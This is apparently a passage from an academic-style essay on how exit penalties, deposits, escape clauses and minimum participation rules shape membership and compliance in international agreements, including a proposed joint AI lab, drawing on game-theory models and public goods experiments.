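Large groups were unstable in the participation game, but in the repeated game a larger group makes any given contribution easier to sustain. Suppose that ten states each contribute 9*c*/*b*, and measure payoffs in units of *c*²/*b*. A member earns 40.5 per period. A state that stayed out of the participation game would earn 72 in every period, because the other nine would keep contributing at a slightly lower level. A state that cheats in the repeated game earns 81 once and then nothing, because everyone else stops contributing. A state with more partners loses more when they stop, while its own contribution costs the same regardless of how many partners it has.

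This advantage lasts only if the group does not ask more of its members. If it raises each member's contribution in proportion to *m* − 1, the extra temptation exactly cancels the advantage, and δ must again be at least one half, whatever the group's size.

The threat to stop forever is also hard to believe. The nine members that kept their promises would lose as much as the one that cheated, and they would soon want to start again. Harstad therefore lets the suspension last for *T* periods and assumes that the members detect cheating with probability *q*. Working through that version, the group can sustain its preferred contribution if

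*q*(δ + δ² + … + δ*ᵀ*) ≥ 1.

With δ at 0.95 and certain detection, a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating. If the members catch cheating only one time in ten, the suspension must last fifteen periods, and at one time in twenty even a permanent suspension is not quite enough. Better monitoring can therefore allow much shorter suspensions.

A penalty that falls only on the cheater would avoid some of the damage to the others. For example, each of the ten members could pay a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. If governments are impatient, with δ at 0.4, the threat of collapse supports a contribution of 7.2 per member without the deposits.

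| Contribution per member, in units of *c*/*b* | Deposit needed, in units of *c*²/*b* | Payoff per member per period, in units of *c*²/*b* |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 0 | 38.9 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 40.5 |

Raising the depth from 8 to 9 more than doubles the deposit but raises the payoff by only about 1 percent. Near the ideal depth, a little more cooperation adds almost nothing to the group's payoff, while the temptation to cheat keeps growing. Members who dislike large deposits therefore have good reason to stop at 8 or even 7.2. The agreement also has to keep a member's deposit when it withdraws, or the member could take its money back and leave instead of cheating. Canada, for example, found its Kyoto target costly and withdrew in 2011.

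Negotiators can also reduce the temptation to cheat. In Harstad's climate model, a country that has built plenty of renewable energy gains less from burning extra fossil fuel, so the best self-enforcing treaty may require more green investment than would otherwise be efficient. Negotiators can instead ask less of members. If members give each other's interests a weight of *w*, as in the modest agreements that attracted more members, the condition for compliance becomes *w* ≤ 2δ, so at a weight of one half, a discount factor of only 0.25 is enough.

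### Harder bargaining over the first terms

A longer view of the future helps states enforce a deal, but Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that it can also delay agreement. States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one to choose.

In Fearon's model, two states must settle on one of two deals. Each state prefers a different deal but would rather have either than none, and both hold out until one gives in. They then play a repeated game in which each is tempted to cheat. When the states are more patient, both deals are easier to enforce, but each state also holds out longer for the deal it prefers, because it puts more value on the years it would enjoy that deal and minds the delay less.

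Suppose the better deal is worth 1 more per year than the worse one, and each state loses 5 per year without a deal. The expected delay in the least efficient equilibrium is then one year if the states discount the future by 10 percent per year, two years at 5 percent, and five years at 2 percent. Uncertainty gives states another reason to wait, because a government can hold out to show that it can tolerate the delay.

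Fearon concludes that states may have more trouble setting up a regime the stronger they expect it to be. The same reasoning should apply to a heavy exit penalty. If a founder of a joint lab can leave after five years with little penalty, it can accept a disappointing share of the votes or data centres in another country. If leaving would be ruinous, every founder has to secure acceptable terms on these points at the start.

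It is unclear how much delay to expect. The model allows only two deals, whereas standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement when states can propose any compromise and know each other's costs. With uncertainty, some models predict delay and others don't. In talks among several states, a government that holds out also risks the others finishing without it. Fearon's evidence comes from cases such as the Kennedy Round of trade talks, where governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. That looks like holding out, although such talks are also slow because they are complicated.

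Fearon used the same idea to question how often weak enforcement keeps agreements shallow. When it does, leaders should be frustrated and looking for ways to improve enforcement. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, was doing neither in 1955. He wrote that year that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it. Fearon accepts that the difficulty of inspecting Soviet weapons mattered, but thinks the dispute over terms mattered more. He also concedes that studies of negotiations tend to make bargaining look like the main obstacle, because states seldom negotiate seriously over deals they could not enforce.

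### Admitting reluctant states later

Governments could often write heavier penalties than they do, and Downs and colleagues suggest that they hold back on purpose. A leader who supports free trade in general may still want to protect an industry during a recession, when the leader would gain more from its lobbyists than they would lose with voters. Leaders who expect this set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when the pressure is severe.

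One solution is to admit only states that will rarely need to cheat. They can agree on deep commitments and heavy penalties because they do not expect to incur the penalties. In 1996 Downs and colleagues left open whether states must choose between a deep agreement and a broad one. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, which they published in 1998, argues that a small group of committed states that admits others later can end up with deeper cooperation than a group that includes everyone from the start.

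A variation on their voting model shows how the order of admission could matter. Suppose its eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, need nine votes for any change of policy. If all eleven start together with no policy, they can deepen cooperation only as far as the ninth state will accept. If the first five start alone and decide by majority, they settle on the third state's policy, as before. They can then adopt the nine-vote rule and admit the other six. The six newcomers and the two least cooperative founders would like to relax the policy, but they have only eight votes, so it stays the same.

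The effect would disappear under a simple majority, because the eleven would vote for what the sixth state prefers regardless of how they had started. The newcomers must also prefer joining on the founders' terms to staying out. That is plausible for a club good, such as access to a lab's models, but much less so for clean air, which they get without joining.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises the possibility that a regime becomes less effective as it adds members. The trade regime decides by consensus, so each new member is another that can object to deeper commitments. Not all important institutions start small, either. Gilligan notes that the International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, about 89 percent of the market economies of the time.

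### The managerial school's best answer

Chayes and Chayes thought nobody could measure the overall rate of compliance, so they did not base their case on it. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and they saw no sensible way to combine these into a single rate. They treated the tendency to comply as a working assumption for people who want to improve treaties. The orchestra story is a strong objection to inferring from compliance statistics that punishment is unnecessary, but a weaker objection to their argument.

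Their better argument is that states seldom use sanctions, because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. The tariff model calculates how long a suspension must last but assumes that the injured state will carry it out. Ronald Mitchell, whose research on oil tankers both sides cite, observed that states which retaliate by breaking the rules themselves often hurt members that have done nothing wrong. A penalty that works automatically and hits only the offender, like a detained ship or a forfeited deposit, answers much of this argument. It does not help when a government breaks the rules because it lacks the money or staff to follow them.

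Chayes and Chayes also defended shallow treaties. They argued that when states doubt others will comply, they may settle for a looser agreement, which critics dismiss as the lowest common denominator but which can be the start of more serious cooperation. Downs and colleagues partly agree. They think new ideas, technologies and changes in relative prices have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they object that governments know more about how to write penalties than about how to bring about such changes, which they understand very little.

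The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Chayes and Chayes argued that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States would have reacted with far more hostility across the board than if no treaty had existed. They offered this as evidence that legal obligations matter, but a government that expects such a reaction is also deterred by the threat of punishment. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai reads Downs and colleagues as showing that this kind of expectation helped sustain some American-Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement. In a later review of research on compliance, Beth Simmons found scholars less interested in defending a school and more interested in testing particular mechanisms.

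## Theory of leaving: how exit penalties change the decision to join

Penalties for cheating or leaving can make an agreement more reliable for its members. But a penalty for leaving does not necessarily bring in more states, because it does not apply to states that never sign.

### States that leave and states that never join

In the participation game, a member that leaves and a state that never joined end up in the same position. An exit penalty separates the two. Let *I*(*m*) be what a state earns as one of *m* members, and *O*(*m* − 1) what it earns outside while the other *m* − 1 cooperate. If leaving costs a penalty of *P*, a member stays as long as

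*I*(*m*) ≥ *O*(*m* − 1) − *P*.

A state that has not yet joined has a third option. It can join and stay, join and leave, or never join. Joining and leaving earns it *O*(*m* − 1) − *P*, which is always worse than never joining, so it joins only if

*I*(*m*) ≥ *O*(*m* − 1).

An exit penalty does not change a state's decision to join if the state knows what membership will bring and takes the other members' conduct as given. This is an inference from the participation game, not a published result. In Harstad's version of the game, each member of a four-state coalition earns 4.5, and a state outside a three-state coalition earns 6. An exit penalty of 2 would stop a fourth member from leaving, because it would then earn only 4. But no fourth state would join in the first place, because it can earn 6 by staying out.

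A penalty on all outsiders, such as a tariff on every non-member's exports, does make joining more attractive, because it lowers the payoff from staying out. In Harstad's version, a coalition of *m* states becomes stable if the tariff costs an outsider at least (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3)/2, which is 1.5 for four members and 31.5 for ten. Barrett and the economist William Nordhaus have proposed trade sanctions of this kind for climate treaties. Okada (2022) objects in *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* that such sanctions could start a trade war and that each country would rather let the others impose them.

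Excluding outsiders from a club good has the same effect as the tariff. A state that never joins a joint lab goes without its models, and so does a state that leaves. A surcharge on departing members, by contrast, affects only states that leave.

An exit penalty can reduce membership even in a world without surprises. Farsighted states can sustain a coalition of five because a state that stays out expects the other four to shrink to three, which would leave it with 6 instead of 8. But if the other four have signed a treaty with an exit penalty above 1.5, the fifth state expects none of them to leave, so it can stay out and earn 12.

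### Leaving after a shock

Governments don't know what membership will be worth to them in ten years. Huysmans and Crombez (2019), in *Making exit costly but efficient*, model a union of two members whose circumstances can change. They had federations in mind, where secession can end in civil war, but the model is general enough to apply to a treaty organisation.

A member's benefit from the union is *θ* + *x*. The first term is what it expected when the union formed, and the second is a later shock, equally likely to be good or bad. Once the member knows the shock, it can stay, leave under the exit clause, or leave by force, which means ignoring the clause. Leaving under the clause costs it a penalty *c*, which goes to the other member, and legal and administrative expenses of *k*. The other member has expenses of its own. Leaving by force costs *f* and also damages the other member, and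 both amounts are larger than the expenses of an orderly exit. Without the option of force, a member leaves when

*θ* + *x* ≤ −(*c* + *k*).

Suppose membership is now worth −6 to state A and 3 to state B, and each would lose 1 by separating. The union yields −3 in total and separation yields −2, so they should separate. If membership were worth 8 to B instead, the union would yield 2 and should continue. But A considers only its own payoffs, −6 from staying and −1 from leaving, so without an exit penalty it leaves in both cases.

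Huysmans and Crombez show that A makes the right choice if its penalty equals B's loss, which is the benefit B gives up plus B's expenses. This loss is 4 in the first case and 9 in the second. In the first case, A pays 4 plus its own expenses of 1, which is less than the 6 it would lose by staying, so it leaves. B receives 4, spends 1 on the separation and is left with the 3 it had before. In the second case, leaving would cost A 10, so it stays. No fixed penalty could produce both results, because A's position is the same in both cases.

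This penalty is state-contingent. It varies with how much the other members lose, so no tribunal has to decide whether the leaver's hardship is genuine. It would still tend to be higher for opportunistic exits. A state that takes a lab's methods home to build a rival does more harm to its partners than one that leaves because it has run out of money, so it would pay more under the same formula. If B is also losing from the union, A can receive a bonus for ending it instead of paying a penalty.

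The weak point of state-contingent penalties is that they depend on measuring what B gains from the union. If A cannot observe those gains, B has a reason to exaggerate them, and Huysmans and Crombez accept that such penalties may then be impossible.

A member's option to leave by force limits how large a useful penalty can be. Suppose that A can walk out by force at a cost of 5, which would also damage B by 4. In the second case above, A will not pay 10 to leave under the clause when it can leave for 5. It walks out, and the two states lose 9 between them, as they would if the penalty were 900. If the treaty sets the penalty at 4 instead, leaving lawfully also costs A 5, and the model assumes that A then prefers the lawful route. The union still breaks up although it was worth keeping, but the states lose only 2 between them. The best available penalty is therefore the smaller of the other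 member's loss and *f* − *k*.

A state that left a joint lab by force would stop its payments and keep whatever models and staff were already in its own country. If the other members held its deposit, leaving this way would be more expensive, because the state would lose that money anyway. A promise to pay later would add much less to the cost.

If states could bargain freely after a shock, the clause would hardly matter, because B could pay A to stay whenever the union was worth keeping. Huysmans and Crombez assume that such bargains often fail, and cite the number of civil wars over secession. They could not test their penalty directly because no federal constitution lets a member leave in return for a payment. Article 50, the European Union's exit clause, does not set a penalty either. In a later article on Brexit, Huysmans and Crombez suggested that Article 50 could have required a departing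 state to keep paying membership fees for some years without any of the benefits.

### Easy exit as insurance

The shocks in that model come from outside the union, but a state may also fear its partners. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans ask why a state would join an organisation whose other members can outvote it.

In the model, the founders are a core, which controls the votes, and weak states, which do not. Both gain from the policies they agree on at the start. The core can then change those policies in ways that help itself and harm the weak states by the same amount. Suppose the initial policies are worth 10 to the core and 4 to the weak states, and that the weak states would lose 3 if they left without a legal right to do so.

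| Protection for weak states | Core's payoff | Weak states' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | −3 |
| Free exit | 14 | 0 |
| Veto | 10 | 4 |

Without protection, the core can take 7 from the weak states before they would rather leave. The weak states foresee this and refuse to join. With free exit, the core can take only 4, and the weak states barely agree to join. The core also prefers free exit to a veto, which would leave it with 10. The organisation may therefore exist because of the right to leave, even though nobody uses it.

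Any penalty for leaving undoes this, because the core can take exactly that much more from the weak states. Daßler and colleagues note that the weak states would then not join voluntarily. They also point out that real majorities rarely take everything they could, so a small exit penalty might not deter any state from joining.

One exception is a weak state that would gain 3.5 by leaving while the core remained bound, for example by using what it had learned. Leaving would earn it 0.5 even after the cost of 3, so the core has to let it have at least that much. The state therefore joins even without a veto or an exit clause. An exit penalty would remove its strong temptation to leave, and with it the protection that temptation provides.

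*Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) consider two states that produce more together than apart. Each year one of them is in the majority and proposes how to divide the output. The other can accept the proposal, block it at a loss to both, or secede if the constitution allows it.

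Suppose that each state produces 10 alone, that together they produce 24, and that a deadlock leaves each with 3 less than it would produce alone. Without a right to secede, the minority has to accept any share above 7, even though it would have had 10 alone. A state accepts this risk if it expects to be in the majority often enough, so the weaker state joins only if the stronger one holds the majority at most 70 percent of the time. If the weaker state can secede for a penalty of 1, it joins even when the stronger state holds the majority up to 87.5 percent of the time, because the stronger state has to offer it more to keep it from leaving.

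| Cost of seceding | Largest share of the time the stronger state can hold the majority |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 70% |

When secession has a cost of 3, the same as a deadlock, the right to secede no longer leads any state to join. Leventoglu and colleagues stress that the right must also be usable in practice. The other members might block a departure, or the states might become so entangled that leaving would be ruinous even if the constitution allowed it. Leaving a joint lab could be ruinous even with no exit penalty, if its members came to run their hospitals and tax offices on its models.

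Constitutions can protect weaker members in other ways, for instance by giving every state equal votes. A lab's rules should be able to do the same. A state that can block changes to the rules has less to fear from being unable to leave, so it may accept a heavier exit penalty than one that the others can outvote.

### Escape clauses

A state in temporary trouble may not want to leave. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study how large a penalty such a state should face for using an escape clause. In their model, two governments have agreed on low tariffs, but domestic industries sometimes press hard for protection, and neither government knows when this will happen.

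Suppose continued cooperation is worth 20 to a government, and breaking the rules would gain it 2 in an ordinary year, 12 in a bad year and 40 in a very bad year. If the penalty for using the escape clause is 1, the government uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves nothing. If the penalty is 5, the government keeps the rules in ordinary years, and in bad and very bad years it uses the clause, accepts the penalty and then returns to the rules. If the penalty is 25, the government never uses the clause, because it would lose only 20 by abandoning the agreement. It keeps the rules in ordinary and bad years, but abandons the agreement permanently in the first very bad year.

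The history of the GATT fits this theory fairly well. Governments used its main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the anti-dumping rules, which did not require them to compensate anyone, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The escape clause also required stronger proof of injury, so the need to compensate was probably not the only reason governments used it less. In the trade agreement of the early 1990s, governments reduced the penalty for using the clause by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use.

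Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses also make an agreement easier to conclude. Fearon had warned that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time. If a government can escape a bad outcome later, it has less reason to hold out at the start. Their argument seems right, but their formal model has two identical countries with no disagreements, so it doesn't really test the point.

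*A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (Karp and Zhao, 2006) models how penalties affect membership. Countries decide whether to join before they know what cutting emissions will cost them. Each member then learns its cost and either makes the cut or pays a fine, and the members share the fines equally. Suppose there are twelve countries and each cut is worth 1 to every country. A cut costs 4 with a probability of 90 percent and 8 otherwise, and almost nothing is lost in collecting the fines.

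| Fine | Members | Expected payoff per member |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 11 | 6.3 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 3.75 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Within a narrow range, a lower fine brings in more members. With seven members and a fine of 3.5, a country that pays gets a seventh of it back, so its net cost is 3. A cheap cut also costs it 3, after counting the benefit to itself, so it makes the cut. With only six members, each would get back a sixth of the fine and would rather pay, so nobody would cut anything. Each of the seven therefore knows that the agreement depends on its membership. A lower fine needs a larger group to be effective, and every state in that larger group is essential.

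A fine of 5 works even in a small group, so no country is essential to a group large enough to be worth joining. At 3.2, it doesn't work even with all twelve countries. Karp and Zhao show that the result depends on returning the fines to members, because otherwise the incentive to make cuts would be the same in a group of any size. The range of fines that avoids both problems is so narrow that I don't expect negotiators to find it, but the model is a counterexample to the idea that cheaper terms always shrink an agreement.

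In this model, members pay a fine for skipping a duty and can't avoid it by withdrawing. In a real treaty they could, so an escape clause is useful only if the penalty for leaving is larger than the penalty for using the clause. A joint lab might let a member in a financial crisis suspend its payments for two years, and charge much more for leaving permanently.

### Why some states want exit to be hard

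All these arguments for easy exit concern the harm a state may suffer inside an agreement, but it may suffer just as much if its partners leave.

Suppose two states each invest 10 in a lab. If both stay, each gets back 16. If one leaves when the research is done, it earns 18 from the methods it takes home and the other gets 4. If both leave, each gets 8. With free exit, each does better by leaving whatever the other does, so both would end up with less than they invested, and neither joins. With an exit penalty of 5, each does better by staying whatever the other does, so both join, each makes a profit of 6, and neither pays the penalty.

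This is consistent with the earlier result that an exit penalty does not affect the decision to join, because that result took the partners' conduct as given, whereas here the penalty changes it. The result here also assumes that neither state can benefit from the lab without joining. If the lab produced a public good, a third state could stay out and rely on the two committed members to provide it.

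Because long commitments also protect investment, the threat of a short agreement can bring in an absent state in the hold-up model of *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012). The threat disappears if the treaty will be long no matter who joins. An exit penalty meant to bring in states the same way should therefore take effect only after the states that matter have joined. If one of them stayed out, the project would then be less secure for everyone, including that state.

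A government may even want an exit penalty to apply to its own country. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider governments that want their successors to protect the environment but would rather not pay for it themselves. A binding treaty constrains those successors. The more often power changes hands, and the more the parties disagree about spending, the more a government values such a treaty.

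In this model, the standard limit of three members applies if governments have no such conflict with their successors. The limit rises to nine if a government gives everything after the present period 70 percent of the weight it otherwise would, and a country's pollution harms each neighbour a tenth as much as it harms the country itself. If pollution instead harms every country equally, the limit stays at three, because the value to a government of disciplining its successors is small compared with the cost of helping everyone else.

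A government that supports a joint lab and expects a hostile successor might welcome a heavy exit penalty, because it would discourage the successor from leaving. A government that thinks its successor might have good reasons to leave would see the same penalty as a danger, and each could be right about its own country.

### Irreversible membership with payments to newcomers

Okada's model has the strictest exit rule, since a state that has joined can never leave. States negotiate in rounds. In each round, the outsiders decide whether to join, and the old and new members then vote on the enlarged coalition and on payments among themselves, which they must approve unanimously.

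In Harstad's example, such a coalition can grow if its members pay a new state to join. Three members earn 2 each and a fourth state earns 6 outside, for a total of 12. If the fourth joins, the total rises to 18, or 4.5 each. The three original members can then each pay it 1, which leaves them with 3.5 each and the fourth state with 7.5. All four are 1.5 better off.

But now each founder would like to leave, since it could earn 6 outside a coalition of three. No set of payments can prevent this, because keeping all four members would take 6 each, or 24 in total, and they have only 18. If the founders couldn't leave, or faced an exit penalty of 2.5, they would stay in after paying the newcomer to join.

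Okada proves that if states are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which all of them join in the first round. A state that held out would either delay the agreement or face a group that had agreed to go ahead without it only because its members expected better terms later, at the holdout's expense. Okada also proves that if each new member raises the combined payoff of the coalition and itself, the coalition grows until it includes every state, however patient the states are, unless nobody ever joins. With n states, this takes at most n − 1 rounds.

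If members may withdraw, the first result still holds but the second does not. Full membership is still possible, but the states may also stay in a small coalition forever. Making membership irreversible therefore does more to prevent bad outcomes than to make good ones possible. The model also assumes that nobody breaks the agreement and that no member's circumstances change, so being unable to leave never hurts anyone.

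Making exit difficult has another advantage when one member is hard to replace. Leventoglu and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in 1991 that a right to secede invites blackmail. Free exit protects a weak state from the majority, but it would also let the only supplier of a lab's chip-making equipment demand a larger share every year by threatening to leave.

### When a higher penalty brings states in

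Huysmans and Crombez assume the union already exists, but their model can be extended to the decision to form it. Suppose that two identical states must each pay to set up a union, that each later has good or bad luck independently of the other, that separating costs each of them 1, and that neither can use force. The table shows each state's expected earnings before the setup cost.

| Value of membership | Free exit | No exit | Penalty equal to the other's loss |
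|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or −6, equally likely | 2.75 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 10 nine times in ten, −30 otherwise | 7.91 | 6 | 7.91 |

In the first row, hardship is common but mild. With free exit, the union survives only if both states avoid hardship, so joining is worth more when exit is impossible. If setting up the union costs each state 3.5, they join only if exit is restricted. In the second row, hardship is rare but severe, and being unable to leave is the greater danger. If setting up the union costs each state 7, they join if exit is free but not if it is impossible.

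The state-contingent penalty does at least as well as the alternatives in both rows. Since the states are identical, each expects to receive as much in penalties from the other as it pays. Both therefore care only about the total value of the union, which this penalty maximizes.

This no longer holds if one state is much more likely to need to leave. In the second example, suppose A has a 20 percent chance of hardship and B has none. With free exit, each expects to earn 7.8. With the state-contingent penalty, B is always compensated and earns 10, while A expects only 5.6. If setting up costs 7, A will not join, even though the penalty is efficient for the union. B could persuade A to join by paying it at least 1.4 when they sign, and would still be better off than with free exit if it paid less than 2.2. Negotiators who want a heavy exit penalty may have to offer better entry terms to the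 states most likely to incur it.

The same reasoning applies to a penalty that mainly deters opportunism. Suppose that raising it from 10 to 20 lowers the chance that a partner leaves from 6 to 5 percent, and that the remaining state would lose 100 if the partner left. The increase then has an expected benefit of 1 to that state. If the state has a 5 percent chance of having to leave and pay the penalty itself, its expected loss from the increase is 0.5, so it becomes more willing to join. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected loss is 2 and it becomes less willing. Once the penalty is high enough to deter all opportunistic exits, raising it further can only make states less willing to join.

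Raising the exit penalty need not keep making states less willing to join. A state that would lose 30 by staying through a hardship will stay and lose 30 whether the penalty for leaving is 40 or 4,000. Most of the effect on membership should therefore come from penalties small enough that a state in trouble might still leave.

Exit penalties can also differ between members. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans suggest special exit penalties for powerful members. These members need exit less as insurance because they can usually get their way by voting, and their departure does the most damage. The difficulty is that they can also refuse to sign an agreement that contains such penalties.

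## Laboratory experiments on joining, contributing and leaving

Experimenters can test the predictions about joining and leaving by having people play games for money. Most of these experiments start from the public goods game. Suppose ten players have €10 each and can pay any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all ten. A player who pays in €1 gets back 20 cents of it, so each does best by paying nothing. But if all ten pay in everything, each ends up with €20.

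Experimenters make the game resemble a treaty by first having each player decide whether to join a coalition. Members must follow the coalition's rule on contributions, while outsiders contribute what they like and still share the benefits.

### Demanding and modest coalitions

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, used this design to test Barrett's prediction that only three states will join. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten that stayed together for ten rounds. A player who contributed *q* points earned ten times the group's total contributions, minus *q*². Someone who cares only about their own payoff contributes 5, because a sixth point costs 11 and returns 10. Each player earns 475 if all ten do this, and 2,500 if all ten contribute 50, which is best for the group.

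Ten groups played under each of five sets of rules. The first had no coalition. The second required each of the *k* coalition members to contribute 5*k*, which is best for the members as a group, and the third required half as much. Under the fourth, members saw how many players had joined, then each proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. The fifth used the same procedure but required all ten players to take part.

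| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution per player | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 12.3 | 905 |
| Members do what is best for their group | 3.5 | 12.1 | 959 |
| Members do half as much | 3.2 | 8.5 | 727 |
| Lowest proposal binds members | 5.1 | 14.8 | 1,060 |
| Lowest proposal binds everyone | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 | 1,418 |

The demanding coalition attracted about as many members as theory predicts. Theory also predicts that the modest coalition would attract six members contributing 15 each, the same amount per member as in a demanding coalition of three. Only about three joined, and with three members the modest rule requires just 7.5 from each. The players therefore got a shallower agreement that was no broader, which counts against Finus and Maus's argument that modest targets can be worthwhile.

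However, the students had little reason to get this decision right. If three players have joined the modest coalition and the other outsiders contribute 5 each, a fourth player raises their own payoff from 550 to 600 by joining. The experimenters paid out one round in ten at a rate of 100 points to the euro, so staying out cost that player 50 cents if that round was paid. To see the gain, the player had to work out that joining would make the other members contribute more. A finance ministry with billions at stake would probably work this out. The experiment shows that lower demands do not automatically attract members, but governments might still respond to them.

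Letting members propose the minimum worked better. In theory it should change nothing, because no member gains by proposing less than what is best for the group. The coalition should again stop at three, but five players joined on average, and members contributed about 83 percent of what was best for their group. Larger coalitions chose less ambitious minimums, with the percentage falling by about seven points for each extra member. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. So the trade-off between depth and breadth appeared when members chose the depth. The statistical evidence is strong that membership increased, but weaker that contributions were higher than with no coalition, since there were only ten groups under each rule.

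Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that more players joined because joining was less risky. A member who saw many free riders could still propose a low minimum, and nobody could overrule it. This power resembles the veto that protects weak states in the model by Daßler and colleagues.

The compulsory version did best, with an average contribution of 27.5 in the last five rounds. Without a coalition, contributions fell from 15.7 in the first five rounds to 8.9 in the last five, a decline common in such games. But no one can compel states to negotiate, so the compulsory version is mainly a benchmark.

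### When members must pay for enforcement

McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, allowed members to break their promises, which the software in the Magdeburg experiment had prevented. Their groups also had ten players. Each player could produce one unit of a good, which cost the producer 7 and was worth 3 to every player, including the producer. Three members are enough to make an agreement worthwhile, because each then gets 9 for a cost of 7. The agreement took effect only if at least three players joined.

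In a second version, members could join and then fail to produce. To discourage this, each member paid about 8 towards inspections, which caught cheaters 80 percent of the time. Cheaters who were caught were fined 6. Membership now cost about 15, so the agreement needed six members to be worthwhile, and the experimenters raised the required number to six. In theory, enforcement costs should therefore double the size of the coalition and raise the group's output from three units to six.

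| Version | Members required | Agreements that took effect | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheating possible | 3 | 96% | 4.1 |
| Cheating possible, members pay for inspections | 6 | 54% | 2.5 |
| No cheating possible, higher production cost | 6 | 62% | 3.8 |
| Cheating possible, members pay for inspections | 10 | 88% | 6.3 |

Production fell instead. The third version helps explain why, since production there costs as much as production and inspections together in the second. With six members required, fewer agreements took effect, but these had more members, so total production hardly changed. Most of the drop came from cheating. About 32 percent of members broke their promise, and those who kept it earned roughly what they would have earned without an agreement.

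Cheating lost money on average, because the expected fine was 4.8 and the gain was 4. But the average loss of 0.8 was worth eight American cents, and the experimenters told players the chance of an inspection and the size of the fine, not the expected fine. Negotiators who set the expected penalty just above the gain from cheating would be relying on every government to estimate both correctly. McEvoy and colleagues conclude that enforcement may have to be stricter than theory suggests.

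The fourth version kept the inspections, but the agreement took effect only if all ten players joined. Members cheated about as often as before, yet production more than doubled because most agreements took effect and nobody could benefit without joining. However, a single player can block the agreement under such a rule. This happened in about one round in nine, in a game where players could see each other's decisions in real time.

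### Minimum participation rules

Negotiators choose the required number of members themselves. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed ratification by at least eleven states that accounted for two thirds of 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), groups of six voted on a minimum number of members before deciding whether to join. In the basic version, contributing cost a player 10 and gave each of the six players 4.5.

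When every contribution was useful, the best outcome was for all six to join. The groups set the minimum at six in 72 percent of rounds, and when they did, all six joined 95 percent of the time. They earned 87.5 percent of the maximum possible.

The experimenters then made any contribution beyond the third worthless, so that the best outcome was for three players to contribute and three to free-ride. This time the groups earned only 69 percent of the maximum. They set the minimum at three in 59 of 120 rounds, but a coalition formed in only 28 of those. Most of the failures happened because a player whose membership was essential refused to join. In 18 cases that player had voted for a minimum of three.

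A player who refused in the basic version earned 10 instead of 13.5, and kept three others from earning 23.5 without contributing. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. But the same six people played together for twenty rounds, so some may also have refused to make the others take a turn. The results come from only six groups in each of the two situations, so a few stubborn players could have had a large effect.

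A joint AI lab could face the same problem with its safety research. Three rich countries that could pay for research everyone would use might still refuse because the others would get it without paying. They would have less to resent if the lab's main product were a club good, which can be withheld from non-members.

A minimum can also make it safer to threaten outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, let players link trade to a public good, so that contributors would impose tariffs on non-contributors. In one version, a single vote created the link. In another, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it that the rest would do better by joining too. Players created the link more often in the first version, but they also failed to cooperate afterwards more often, and they did better overall in the second. Unlike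 an exit penalty, these tariffs also affect players who never join.

### Free exit with rewards and fines

In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) tested how the freedom to leave changes the effect of incentives. Their 144 students in Brescia, Italy, played in groups of six that changed every round. A player could help the other five by paying 10 points to give them a total of 20. After ten practice rounds, some players received 5 points for helping and others were fined 5 for not helping. Under either incentive, a player still earned more by not helping. Half of the students could also sit out any round without penalty, neither giving nor receiving anything.

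| Incentive | Players who helped, no exit | Players who helped, free exit | Decisions to sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 21% | 1% |
| Fine | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Reward | 32% | 49% | 2% |

Fines worked much better than rewards when everyone had to play, but rewards did slightly better when players were free to leave. The percentages in the table exclude players who sat out. Counting them widens the gap, to about 48 percent helping under rewards and 38 percent under fines. The players who left most often under fines had been the least helpful in the practice rounds, which suggests they left to avoid the fine.

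The players' earnings differ more, but this difference exaggerates the advantage of rewards. Players started with 100 points and finished with an average of 172 under rewards and 115 under fines. Helping itself created about 48 points per player under rewards and 38 under fines. The rest of the gap is money that the experimenter paid out as rewards or took away as fines. An international lab would have to raise the money for rewards from its own members.

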